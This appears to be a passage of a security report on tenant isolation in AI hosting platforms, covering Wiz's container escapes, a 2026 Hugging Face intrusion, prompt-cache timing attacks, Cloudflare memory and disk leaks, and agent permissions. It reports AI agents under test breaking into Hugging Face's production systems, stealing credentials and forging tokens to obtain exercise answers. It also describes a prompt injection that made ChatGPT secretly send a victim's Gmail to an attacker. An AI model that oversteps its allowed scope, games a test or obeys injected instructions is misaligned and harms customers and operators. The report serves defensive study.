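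The researchers' other upload was an application for Spaces, the service that hosts demonstrations. A customer supplies a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building and starting a container. The researchers first put their code in the instruction that starts the finished application, and found that the code was well isolated and could reach little. They then moved it to an instruction that runs during the build.

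The build ran in a different environment, connected to an internal registry where Hugging Face stored finished container images. The registry served many customers and did not restrict a build to its own images, so code in one customer's build could download or overwrite every other customer's images. An attacker could have replaced the image of a popular application and run their own program under its owner's name. Wiz recommended requiring authentication even for internal registries.

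### Replicate: a queue that customers shared

Replicate also runs models for customers, who upload each one as a complete container. In *The risk in malicious AI models*, Wiz describes uploading a malicious container, sending it a request through Replicate's website, and gaining administrator rights inside it.

The pod had no special privileges and no service account, so the researchers had no Kubernetes token to steal. But their container shared a network connection with a second container in the pod, and had permission to inspect and alter network traffic. They saw that the second container kept an open, unencrypted connection to Redis, an in-memory database that Replicate used as a queue for customers' requests and the models' responses.

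The database required a password, which the researchers could not find. But the neighbouring container had already logged in, so they inserted commands into its connection and the database ran them. Each request in the queue contained the customer's prompt, the name of the model, some details about the user, and a web address for progress updates. The researchers took one request out of the queue, replaced the address with that of their own server, and put the request back. Their server then received the prompt and the model's answer, and they showed that the server could change the answer.

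They designed the test to use a request from their own second account, and Wiz says that nobody compromised any customer's data. An attacker could have done the same to other customers' requests, including those to private models. If the insurer had used Replicate, the attacker could have read the claims it sent and changed the decisions it received. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024 and praises Replicate for fixing it promptly, but does not describe the fix.

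### SAP AI Core: a training job

When a customer of SAP AI Core uploads a description of a training job, SAP starts a pod to run it, so Wiz's researchers could start a pod without exploiting a flaw. Their report, *SAPwned*, describes two barriers that SAP had put around the pod. A companion container running Istio blocked most network traffic. An admission controller, which checks a pod's settings before the pod starts, refused dangerous ones such as running with administrator rights.

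The controller allowed some settings that it should have blocked. One let the researchers choose their job's user ID, and they chose the one that Istio uses. Istio does not filter its own traffic, so the job could then connect to anything on the internal network. Another setting exposed an Istio access token, which the researchers used to read details of the network's layout.

Many of the services on that network did not ask who was calling:

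- A logging service displayed its own settings, including keys to a store of logs from SAP's systems and customers' jobs.
- Six shared file systems held customers' code and training datasets, arranged in folders by customer number.
- A server for installing software on the cluster gave out passwords for SAP's container registry and its package store. The passwords allowed changes as well as reading, so an attacker could have tampered with software that SAP then ran for its customers.

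The installation server also accepted commands, and the researchers used it to install a pod with full administrator rights. From that pod, they could have read other customers' models and data and interfered with their jobs.

The researchers could also read the keys that customers had given SAP so that jobs could fetch data from elsewhere. They looked up the keys for their own account and found working credentials, stored in plain text, for their Amazon storage, SAP database and container images. So data that a customer had never uploaded to SAP could also have been exposed. The insurer cannot repair its provider's network, but it can limit this kind of exposure by giving the platform a key that opens only the data for the job.

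Wiz reported its findings to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the exposed secrets on 16 February, but twelve days later Wiz reported that it had bypassed the patch using two new vulnerabilities. On 15 May, nearly sixteen weeks after the first report, SAP released fixes for everything Wiz had found.

Wiz argues that the attack would have been a minor incident if the internal services had required authentication. That seems right, because without authentication, every new way past the traffic filter gave access to the same data.

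### NVIDIA's Container Toolkit: from the container to its host

At Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, the researchers used connections and settings available to their workload. A flaw in the software that starts containers gives an attacker a more direct way out of the container. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use the company's graphics processors, is an attractive target because nearly every AI provider needs those processors. Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho described an attack on it at the Black Hat security conference in 2025.

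A container needs driver libraries to use a graphics processor. When the container starts, the toolkit mounts them, making files from one place appear in another. A malicious container image could include paths that lead outside the container, so the toolkit checks for these. In the flaw found in 2024, CVE-2024-0132, it checked each path only once, before mounting anything. Mounting changes the file system, so a path that was safe during the check may lead somewhere else afterwards.

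Wiz built an image with two library paths that both passed the check. Mounting the first turned the second into a link to the host's root directory, and the toolkit then mounted all the host's files inside the container. Unlike the race in Diffusers, this attack doesn't depend on timing. The attacker only needs to control the container image, and many AI platforms give every customer that control. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

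The researchers' slides end by citing another flaw, CVE-2025-23266. While preparing a container, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with high privileges. The helper accepted environment variables (named settings) from the container image, including one that tells a program to load an extra library. An attacker's image could therefore make the helper run the attacker's code outside the container. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

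Ben-Sasson and Riancho tried the 2024 flaw on Replicate and on Paperspace, an AI service owned by the cloud company DigitalOcean. They reached the host's files from their container on both services. The consequences depended on what else was on each host.

At Replicate, the researchers found the password to a central Redis queue. In the earlier study they had no password and had to use a neighbour's connection. Replicate's repairs had evidently left a shared queue in place, with its password on machines that ran customers' containers. According to the slides, an attacker could potentially have read and interfered with prompts and answers for both private and public models.

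At DigitalOcean, the host held Kubernetes credentials that let the researchers list more than 700 machines and fetch a secret. They report that the credentials exposed customers' models, source code and secrets. An attacker there could have taken the insurer's model and the keys to other systems it had connected, whereas an attacker at Replicate would have had to work through the queue. The flaw therefore seems to have been somewhat less serious at Replicate, although exposing the contents of its queue would still have been damaging.

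Both providers and NVIDIA worked with Wiz on fixes. Updating the toolkit closes this way out of the container, but an attacker who discovers a different one would still find the same things on the host.

### July 2026: a dataset exposes Hugging Face's own files

An intruder used a malicious dataset to enter Hugging Face's production systems, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises carried out the intrusion, looking for the answers to the exercises. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

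When someone publishes a dataset, a Hugging Face program called a worker can open the files to show visitors the first rows. On 10 July the intruders found 14 access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed in a public dataset. OpenAI's technical report says the tokens gave the intruders write access to the site.

The next day they uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file can point to data in another file, and this one pointed to a file on Hugging Face's machine. The worker opened that file and returned its contents as rows of data. Those contents were the worker's environment variables, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

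Data first leaked three minutes after the upload. Within another half hour, the intruders had shared the stolen credentials with each other. Later that day, a different HDF5 file made a worker return part of its own memory.

The intruders had earlier tried to make a worker request the metadata service's address, but the security software company Elastic notes that Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses blocked them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the list applied only to remote addresses, so it did not stop the worker from opening local files.

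Hugging Face said in its 16 July notice that the dataset had used two methods to run code. The later timeline corrected this, since the HDF5 file ran no code. The dataset exposed production credentials even though a scanner searching it for malicious instructions would have found none.

### From reading files to running code

About eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure, the intruders ran their first command on a worker. Their attack used Jinja, as attacks through malicious chat templates do. A dataset can include a description of where its parts are stored, and Hugging Face's loader processed this description as a Jinja template without a sandbox. The intruders put an expression in the template that gained access to Python and ran their program.

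They eventually ran code on 41 workers, by OpenAI's count, and controlled them through Hugging Face's own site. A script on each infected worker checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results to the same place. As with the ARTEX malware, a defender who watches for connections to suspicious sites would miss this traffic.

Once their code was running on a worker, the intruders could query the metadata service directly, bypassing the list of permitted addresses. The service gave them temporary credentials for the node, which were of limited use by themselves. In one attempt that OpenAI describes, the credentials revealed details of the node and its pod, but Kubernetes refused requests for secrets and for wider listings.

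The intruders soon got past these limits by using the node's identity to request new tokens for service accounts. With these tokens they entered a more privileged program on the node, and from there they gained full control of the machine. They also collected secrets from the cluster, including keys to the company's cloud accounts, databases, private network, messaging system and source code.

### Stolen credentials open further clusters

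Late on 11 July, the intruders read a secret belonging to a connector, a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. According to noze, somebody had mistakenly put the connector's account in a group with unlimited administrator rights, and the same credential worked on several clusters. In noze's view, that mistake mattered more than all the newly discovered software flaws in the attack.

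The accounts disagree about how much access the credential gave. According to noze's summary of the timeline, it gave administrator rights across several internal clusters. OpenAI reports that the intruders gained administrator-level but read-only access to one connected cluster and created a privileged pod in another. In both accounts, a credential available to a dataset worker gave access to systems unrelated to displaying datasets. According to OpenAI, the intruders went from their first command on one worker to high-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

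The stolen secrets included a signing key that Hugging Face used to create access tokens. Even if the company had cancelled the stolen tokens, the intruders could have kept making valid ones until it replaced the key. They used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file containing material for one of the hacking tests from a user's account. This download is the breach's clearest example of one user's upload leading to the exposure of another user's data.

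They also used a stolen key to join the company's private network, through which they downloaded source code and, according to noze, reached 181 devices.

### What the intruders took

The table combines what Hugging Face and OpenAI have reported.

| | Read or copied | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' models, datasets and applications | Five datasets that appear to contain hacking tests or their solutions | No tampering found |
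| Customer records | Information about searches on the dataset server | No change reported |
| The dataset server's internal database | Some contents | Nothing written |
| Hugging Face's source code | Four private repositories | A draft change, which the intruders never merged |
| Published software packages and container images | No customer packages affected | Files match their expected hashes |
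| Internal credentials | Keys for clouds, databases, the private network, messaging and outside services | The intruders used some to create pods in other clusters |

The review that noze summarises found no unauthorised changes or branches in the source code, but OpenAI says the intruders modified a private repository, opened a draft change and triggered the company's automatic tests, which ran their code. The draft was closed and its branch deleted. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only what remained afterwards.

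OpenAI also says intruders copied selected rows from private datasets into public ones. It does not say whether all of those rows came from the five datasets Hugging Face counted.

According to noze, network records rule out a bulk copy of the internal database. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that such a finding does not mean that nothing left the company. Some material certainly did. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-monitoring team reports that it retrieved 510 of 544 objects that the intruders had stored in two public repositories. The objects included largely intact stolen files, so other people may have copied them too.

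The logs were also hard to read because the intruders had encoded their traffic. A plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding the traffic.

The intruders took only a small number of customer datasets, probably more because of their aim than because of Hugging Face's defences. They wanted answers to particular tests and took files that seemed to contain them. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, an engineer who co-wrote the timeline, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An intruder who wanted customers' private models could have stolen the same signing key and used it to look for them.

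### What Hugging Face repaired

Hugging Face closed both routes through the dataset loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the checks on new pods in its clusters and advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Forkast reports that, to limit what a compromised worker could reach, Hugging Face also blocked pods from the metadata service and gave the connector separate credentials for each cluster.

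Wiz had taken the same path through the metadata service in 2024, starting from a different Hugging Face service, and had recommended blocking it. According to noze, pods on the cluster attacked in 2026 could still reach the metadata service until after the breach. It's unclear from the public accounts why. Hugging Face may have applied the advice only to the systems Wiz tested, or someone may have later undone the change.

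The company also changed its alert handling so that an urgent alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. Several of its security tools had detected parts of the attack, much of which took place over a weekend, but nothing connected the signals in time or raised their urgency.

### Running the upload was expected

All of these platforms are meant to run or open uploads, and the damage came from what the uploads could access. The July intruders exploited a flaw to run code, but a platform that accepts files from strangers has to expect such flaws.

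Two details from these cases support this view. Wiz put the same kind of malicious code in two parts of a Hugging Face application. It found little to attack from the running program, but the code in the build led it to a registry full of other customers' images. The July intruders took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. They had administrator rights inside its container and used it as a base for days. Modal says that its isolation held, and OpenAI found no sign that the intruders had compromised the platform beneath the container, though it is unclear how hard they tried.

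The weaknesses were mostly ordinary. A reachable metadata service, an internal server without a password and an account with too many rights could all occur on a platform unrelated to AI. Willison quotes the conclusion of Hugging Face's timeline that automated attacks make such weaknesses "more expensive for defenders". The intruders made 7,677 of their recorded actions, about 44%, on 11 July. A human team could have found the same openings, but probably not at that speed.

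### Demonstrations and a real intrusion

Wiz's researchers had reason to stop before opening another customer's data. The table separates what they and the July intruders demonstrably did from what their access appeared to allow.

| Upload | What happened | What the access appeared to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Model at Hugging Face, 2024 | Researchers read secrets in the cluster | Opening other customers' private models |
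| Application build at Hugging Face, 2024 | Researchers gained write access to a shared registry | Replacing other customers' applications |
| Container at Replicate, 2024 | Researchers redirected a request in a test using their own accounts | Reading and altering other customers' prompts and answers |
| Training job at SAP, 2024 | Researchers listed customers' files and retrieved keys from their own account | Using other customers' keys and controlling their jobs |
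| Container at DigitalOcean, 2025 talk | Researchers listed the cluster's machines and fetched a secret | Taking other customers' models, code and secrets |
| Dataset at Hugging Face, 2026 | Intruders copied private customer data, internal code and credentials | Reaching other private data on the connected systems |

The providers confirmed and repaired the problems, which is good evidence that the routes existed. The demonstrations are a poor guide to how common such routes are, however. Wiz sells cloud security, and these publications describe platforms that its researchers broke into. They do not give the number of platforms that the researchers tried and failed to break into, so readers cannot calculate what share of the tested platforms were vulnerable.

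The July breach confirmed, as the demonstrations could not, that an upload can lead to real customers' data on a working platform while the company's security team is on duty. It is also unusually well documented. Victims of ordinary attacks rarely see the attacker's side, but Hugging Face recovered logs from the intruders' base, and OpenAI had its own records of the test.

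## What leaks through caches, memory and services that tenants share?

A customer can sometimes learn about another customer's data just by using the same service, without uploading a malicious file or breaking out of a container. The server may respond faster because it has already processed the other customer's text, or it may assign memory or disk space that still holds some of that text.

### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster answer

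A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the prompt and calculates two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, using those numbers at every step. The server keeps them in a key-value (KV) cache in the graphics processor's memory.

In most language models, the values computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same 1,000 tokens, the server can cache the values for those tokens from the first prompt and reuse them for the second. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's label, and reuses blocks for a new prompt until a label doesn't match. Providers say they keep cached text for anywhere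 from about five minutes to 24 hours.

Caching saves time and money. But if all customers share one cache, a customer who gets an unusually fast reply can infer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

### Testing a guess with a clock

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) measured the time saved by caching on an idle vLLM server with one NVIDIA L40S graphics processor. When the first 1,024 tokens of a prompt were already cached, requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. The example below uses 68 milliseconds and assumes the saving is proportional to the number of tokens.

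Suppose each of the insurer's prompts opens with the claimant's name, followed by standard rules, for a total of 1,024 tokens. A stranger has a copy of the rules and wants to know whether a certain person has made a claim. Everything apart from reading those tokens takes 50 milliseconds.

1. The stranger sends 1,024 tokens of random text, which nobody else can have sent. The reply takes 50 + 68 = 118 milliseconds.
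2. He sends the person's name followed by the rules. If the insurer has not recently sent that text, the first block fails to match and the reply again takes 118 milliseconds.
3. If the insurer has sent it, the server skips all 1,024 tokens and replies in 50 milliseconds.

He could treat any reply faster than 84 milliseconds, the midpoint, as a match. If network delays vary with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, he will be wrong about 4.5% of the time. That is accurate enough to check one suspicion, but not to search a long list. If he tries 1,000 names and one is right, about 45 wrong names will also look like matches. His first attempt also puts the guess in the cache, so he has to wait for it to expire before he can repeat the test.

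The leak also depends on the order of the prompt. If the insurer puts the rules first and the name last, right and wrong guesses both reuse the rules. A right guess then saves only about one more block, or 1 millisecond, than a wrong one, so a single measurement is hardly better than chance at telling them apart. The insurer also benefits from this order because all its prompts can reuse the rules.

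### An audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same effect to find out which commercial services shared a cache between customers. They tested 17 providers in September and October 2024, using their own accounts for both victim and attacker.

Each test compared two sets of 250 response times. For the first set, the victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. For the second, the attacker account sent fresh random letters. The researchers asked for only one token of output, so that the response time depended mostly on prefill.

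If a service does not share its cache, the two sets should look alike. The researchers compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates

*D* = the largest value, over all times *t*, of *H*(*t*) − *M*(*t*).

Here *H*(*t*) is the share of the first set answered within time *t*, and *M*(*t*) is the same share for the second set. For example, if 60% of the first set but only 20% of the second are answered within 200 milliseconds, *D* is at least 0.4. The researchers reported sharing only if a *D* that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 response times in each set, that probability is roughly e^(−250*D*²), so *D* had to exceed about 0.27, or slightly more after a correction for repeated testing.

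Researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing involved an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

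The test can miss caching. DeepSeek's service reported cache hits in its replies, but the researchers found no difference in its response times. Accuracy in classifying prompts was fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens but fell towards chance as prompts became very short.

Gu and colleagues told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model. The audit showed that customers' prompts could affect other customers' response times, but it did not confirm that anyone had learned a real customer's prompt. Its list of providers is two years old. Sun and Xiao report that commercial services now limit each cache to a single organisation, workspace or account.

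### From checking guesses to recovering prompts

An attacker who cannot guess the whole prompt might try to recover it one token at a time, testing every possible next token and keeping the one that produces a cache hit. Gu and colleagues could not make this work on commercial services because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. A single wrong token also makes every later guess fail, since a cache hit requires the whole opening to match. They describe an earlier simulated attack that needed more than 200 measurements per token and a way to clear the cache between measurements.

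*I Know What You Asked* (2025), by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, presents PromptPeek, an attack that avoids measuring tiny differences in time. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the attack combines cache sharing in programs such as vLLM and SGLang with the rules these programs use to decide which request to serve next.

One such rule serves the request with the longest cached opening first. Sun and Xiao explain that the attacker sends a guess with dummy requests before and after it. If the guess contains the right next token, more of it matches the cache, so the server moves it ahead of the dummies. The attacker then only has to observe the order of the replies to learn whether the guess was right.

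PromptPeek therefore assumes that strangers share a cache, that the server gives priority to long matches, and that the victim's text stays in the cache through many guesses. The second assumption is weaker now. Sun and Xiao read the code and documentation of ten serving engines, including vLLM and SGLang, and found that all admit waiting requests in order of arrival by default. PromptPeek demonstrates an attack on serving software, but it does not confirm that anyone has stolen customers' prompts this way.

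### Reading the cache through the queue

Serving requests in order of arrival creates a different leak, which Sun and Xiao use in their attack. The server works in steps and can process a limited number of tokens in each. When it skips the cached part of a prompt, the requests queued behind that prompt are processed sooner. The attacker sends small requests just before and after the guess and counts how many steps they take to finish. He doesn't need the reply to the guess.

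The researchers measure success by advantage, the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of giving that answer when it is not. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. They replayed recorded traffic on their own vLLM server at up to half its capacity. With a single attempt, the test scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

The attack works only if no other request arrives during a short window. To test a 1,024-token text at half capacity, the attacker has to send 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. On the L40S, once other customers send more than about ten requests a second, no burst is fast enough to give the attacker an 80% chance of a clear window. Large services also spread requests across many servers. If they do so without considering what each server has cached, one attempt tests only the server it reaches. Busy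 services are harder targets, but the attacker can wait for a quiet period as long as the text stays cached. The experiments did not expose any customer's data.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is a separate cache for each account. In vLLM, a provider can add a salt, an extra value that goes into the first block's label. Two accounts with different salts then get different labels for the same text, so their cache entries never match. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) dates this feature to version 0.9.

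*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much performance is lost by separating tenants' caches and proposed SafeKV, which instead shares only text that a classifier labels harmless. *CachePrune* (2026) also keeps only the sensitive parts of prompts out of the shared cache. Other proposals keep the shared cache and add measures meant to disguise its effect on response times.

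| Defence | Effect on the timing leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each account | Closes it between accounts | First token arrives 2.3–8.9% later on Llama-2-13B and 8.3–38.9% later on Llama-2-70B |
| Delaying a cached reply until it looks uncached | Sun and Xiao's attack still had an advantage of 0.96–0.99 | Customers lose the faster reply, but the provider still saves computing time |
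| Random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds | The advantage stayed above 0.98 | Cutting it to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15–4.9 seconds per reply |
| Sharing only text judged harmless | Strangers can still test for any text that remains shared | SafeKV is meant to keep most of the speed of a shared cache |

Researchers disagree about how much separate caches slow responses. Gu and colleagues expected the slowdown to be small, because different customers' prompts rarely begin with the same long text. SafeKV reports that, in one public collection of chatbot conversations, 25.5% of cached text could be reused between users and 7.1% within one user's own requests. In a collection of standard tasks, reuse between users was 63.1% and reuse within a user was zero. The insurer's prompts resemble neither collection. They share the insurer's own rules, which a private cache can still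 reuse, so the insurer would probably lose little speed.

Selective sharing depends on the classifier detecting sensitive text. It may recognise a name or a card number but miss a sentence about an unannounced merger, which can be just as secret.

Sun and Xiao prove that no way of hiding a shared cache can keep its full benefit to customers, because any speed-up a customer can notice is also evidence that somebody else sent the text. If an attacker's advantage is at most *ε*, a customer's gain from text written by *k* other accounts is at most of the order of *kε*. When *ε* is zero, customers gain nothing from each other's text and only the provider saves. The proof assumes that processing time doesn't depend on a prompt's content, so it doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the model.

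Giving each account its own salt doesn't separate users who share an account. If the insurer offers a chatbot to policyholders through a single account, the provider sees only one customer, and the policyholders share a cache. Sun and Xiao recommend that whoever knows the boundaries between groups of users, here the insurer, pass them on so that each group gets its own salt.

### Cloudflare's model returned other customers' text

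Timing attacks reveal whether a text is in memory. In August and September 2026, a fault at the cloud company Cloudflare exposed the text itself in other users' replies. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the fault to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in the model-serving software SGLang.

*Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, explains how Cloudflare splits each request between two servers. One processes the prompt and fills the KV cache, and the other copies the cache and writes the answer. For speed, the servers do not erase a page of cache memory between requests, so the old data stays there until the next request overwrites it.

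KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) describes how GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare answered some long prompts using parts of other customers' requests. Cloudflare offered the model for prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the server that handled the first stage of processing held only 681,280. SGLang rejected a prompt that exceeded this limit and replaced it with a one-token placeholder, but the request still went on to the second server. The first server had written only one page of memory, while the second read all the pages reserved for the full prompt. The other pages still held parts of other customers' requests, and the model wrote a fluent answer from them.

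The fault affected 155 replies between 27 August and 9 September and is confirmed to have exposed real customer data. Cloudflare has found no sign that anyone exploited it deliberately, and the affected requests look like ordinary use with long documents. The public accounts do not say how many customers' text appeared in the replies or whether Cloudflare informed those customers.

Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before launch but expected SGLang to return an error. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's tests checked status codes and streaming, but not whether the answers were correct. The faulty replies had the normal success status code. Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, but described it as causing nonsense answers. A leak of this kind looks like an ordinary model error to someone who doesn't recognise that the text comes from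 a stranger's document.

Gadi Evron of the security firm Knostic reported the leak late on 8 September. Cloudflare reproduced it the next day, within 25 minutes of declaring an incident. The company withdrew the model and restored it that evening with a larger cache and a corrected engine. Cloudflare mentioned only "increased errors" on its status page that day and gave the full explanation nearly seven weeks later.

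Salts would probably not have prevented this, because they stop one account's prompt from matching another's blocks, and here the server read old pages without looking for a match. SGLang now rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines. Its developers also found related faults, in which data from a cancelled request could arrive late and end up in another customer's cache. An optional checksum can detect damaged transfers, but it is off by default because it slows the server and does not yet work with every model design.

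### Leftover data on disk

In September 2026 Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a similar problem with disks, in which a container could read data left by earlier workloads. Its Containers service runs many customers' programs on shared servers, and its Sandboxes service uses the same system to run untrusted code, including code written by AI agents. Oren Yomtov of the security firm Accomplish had reported the flaw on 4 September.

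The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026) attributes the flaw to Cloudflare having switched off the step that normally wipes disk space before reuse. Each server allocated space in 64-kilobyte blocks, which returned to a common pool when a customer deleted a container. If a new container wrote only 4 kilobytes to a block, the other 60 still held the previous customer's data. The researchers wrote 4 kilobytes to a block and then read the whole block.

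Leftover material turned up in 18 of 24 attempts, and on 20 of 22 underlying machines across four continents. It included databases, browser profiles and files containing credentials. An attacker could not choose a victim or reach a running container's data, but a stolen password can be useful whoever it belongs to.

The researchers' access to real customers' data is confirmed, though they took care to limit it. They say their programs printed only counts and format checks, and Cloudflare says the researchers later deleted the data they had recovered. Cloudflare searched its disk records for the same technique and found only authorised tests. It has not said how far back those records go or when it switched off wiping, so earlier theft remains possible.

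Cloudflare turned wiping back on, which stopped the researchers' method by 14 September. But old data remained on disks already in use and in stored copies of container images, so Cloudflare had to replace every running container's disk and clear those copies. It finished on 19 September.

### Leftovers and errors in graphics memory

Graphics processors have also failed to clear memory between programs. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. It let a program read data that the previous one had left in the processor's small, fast working memory. The researchers used a separate program on the same machine to reconstruct a language model's answers. The attacker had to run code on the victim's graphics processor, which a user of an ordinary chatbot service cannot do. The laboratory demonstration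 did not confirm that any cloud customer's data was exposed.

Sharing a graphics processor can also let one tenant damage another's model. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a row of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip.

In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor with an attack they called GPUHammer. Flipping one bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%. A weight stored in a common 16-bit format has an exponent that sets its size. Flipping the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and has far more effect than the others.

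The attacker must run code on the same processor as the victim and get the victim's weights placed next to memory he controls, and error correction must be off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the chip repair a single flipped bit. It stopped the attack but slowed the processor somewhat and used some of its memory. A customer who rents a whole graphics processor isn't exposed to this attack from other tenants. The researchers damaged their own models and exposed no customer's data.

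### Messages left in ChatGPT's package store

Separate containers and clean memory do not keep tenants apart if the containers can exchange messages through another service. ChatGPT runs users' code in isolated containers without direct internet access. When the code needs extra software, the container fetches it from an internal package store. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that containers could also attach notes to packages in the store, and that containers from any account could read them. The security company Check Point published the finding in September 2026. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) reports that Check Point compared the store to a shared clipboard.

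The channel exposed a victim's data only if the attacker first got a prompt injection into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation. The injected prompt made ChatGPT check the package store for further instructions during an ordinary reply. ChatGPT followed them, fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the store for the attacker's session, while still answering the victim's question as usual. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, the attacker needed neither a stolen password nor their own server to receive the data.

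As with the shared queue at Replicate, customers had no direct connection to each other but could all reach one internal service. The containers needed to download packages, but nothing in the published accounts suggests they needed to write notes, so read-only access would probably have closed the channel. It would not have stopped the prompt injection, and the attacker could have looked for another way to send the data out.

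OpenAI has shut down the package store that Check Point used to show that data could cross between accounts. There are no reports of victims, but Check Point warns that other AI platforms may have similar services.

### Asana's connector for AI tools

In June 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, found a simpler fault in a connector it had recently released. The connector let AI tools read and change a customer's Asana data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link AI systems to other software. A bug could show some of one organisation's data to people using the connector at another. Asana took the connector offline, and press reports said about 1,000 customers were affected. Asana acknowledged that real data may have been exposed, which is weaker evidence than Cloudflare's count of replies that contained such data.

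A normal request to the connector could return the wrong organisation's information, even without a malicious user. Databases that search documents by meaning carry a related risk. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a tenant who retrieves another tenant's private document by wording a query to closely match its meaning. The paper recommends that every request carry a token naming the tenant, and that the model server, the cache and the document search each check the token before returning data. A check only where requests enter the system would not help if a later component mixed up two customers.

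## Why do deployed AI agents hold more access than they need?

Tenant isolation does not limit what an agent can open inside its own organisation, so an insurer's claims agent may still have access to personnel files.

### Where the extra access comes from

If a developer deploys an agent without choosing an identity for it, the platform supplies one. The platform has no information about which files the agent will need, so it tends to grant access to too many. Google Cloud's *IAM を使用した Vertex AI のアクセス制御*, a Japanese edition of its documentation from July 2025, states that Vertex AI's service agents have read-only access to all the storage in a project (a customer's grouping of resources) and all the project's data in BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large datasets.

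Ready-made roles, which are bundles of permissions, also often include more permissions than a customer needs. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns of this and recommends custom roles. IAM (identity and access management) is the system that controls what each identity may do.

Developers also find it hard to predict what an agent will need. A payroll program calls the same functions every month, so its developer can list the permissions they require. A language model chooses its tools as it works, partly based on what it has just read. An agent that handles insurance claims may need only the policy for one claim, but a police report, an exchange rate and the claimant's earlier claims for another. The developer therefore grants access to everything that any claim might need, and the agent has all of that access for every claim.

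Sharing an agent among users also increases the access it needs. Suppose the insurer has 200 claims handlers, each allowed to open files from one region. If they all use one agent with one service account, that account must be able to open files from every region. The storage service receives only the agent's identity, so it can't apply the access limits of the handler who made the request.

Missing permissions also get more attention than unnecessary ones because they cause errors. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user named oumaima had deployed an agent and could not tell which identity it was using. Another user suggested adding the missing role to the default identity for Vertex AI agents. That might well have fixed the error, but Google creates one such identity per project, so every other agent in the project that used the default would have gained the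 permission too.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone gets to perform an action they don't have permission to perform themselves. The program has legitimate authority to perform the action but doesn't check who is requesting it.

The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. It also let users choose where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file in that directory. The user didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

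Vectra AI's *Transitive Access Abuse* describes nearly the same fault in Document AI, Google's service for extracting information from documents. A user who starts a batch job names one storage bucket to read from and another for the results. The service reads the files with its own permissions rather than the user's. Someone allowed to run batch jobs could therefore name a bucket they can't open and have its contents delivered to a bucket of their own.

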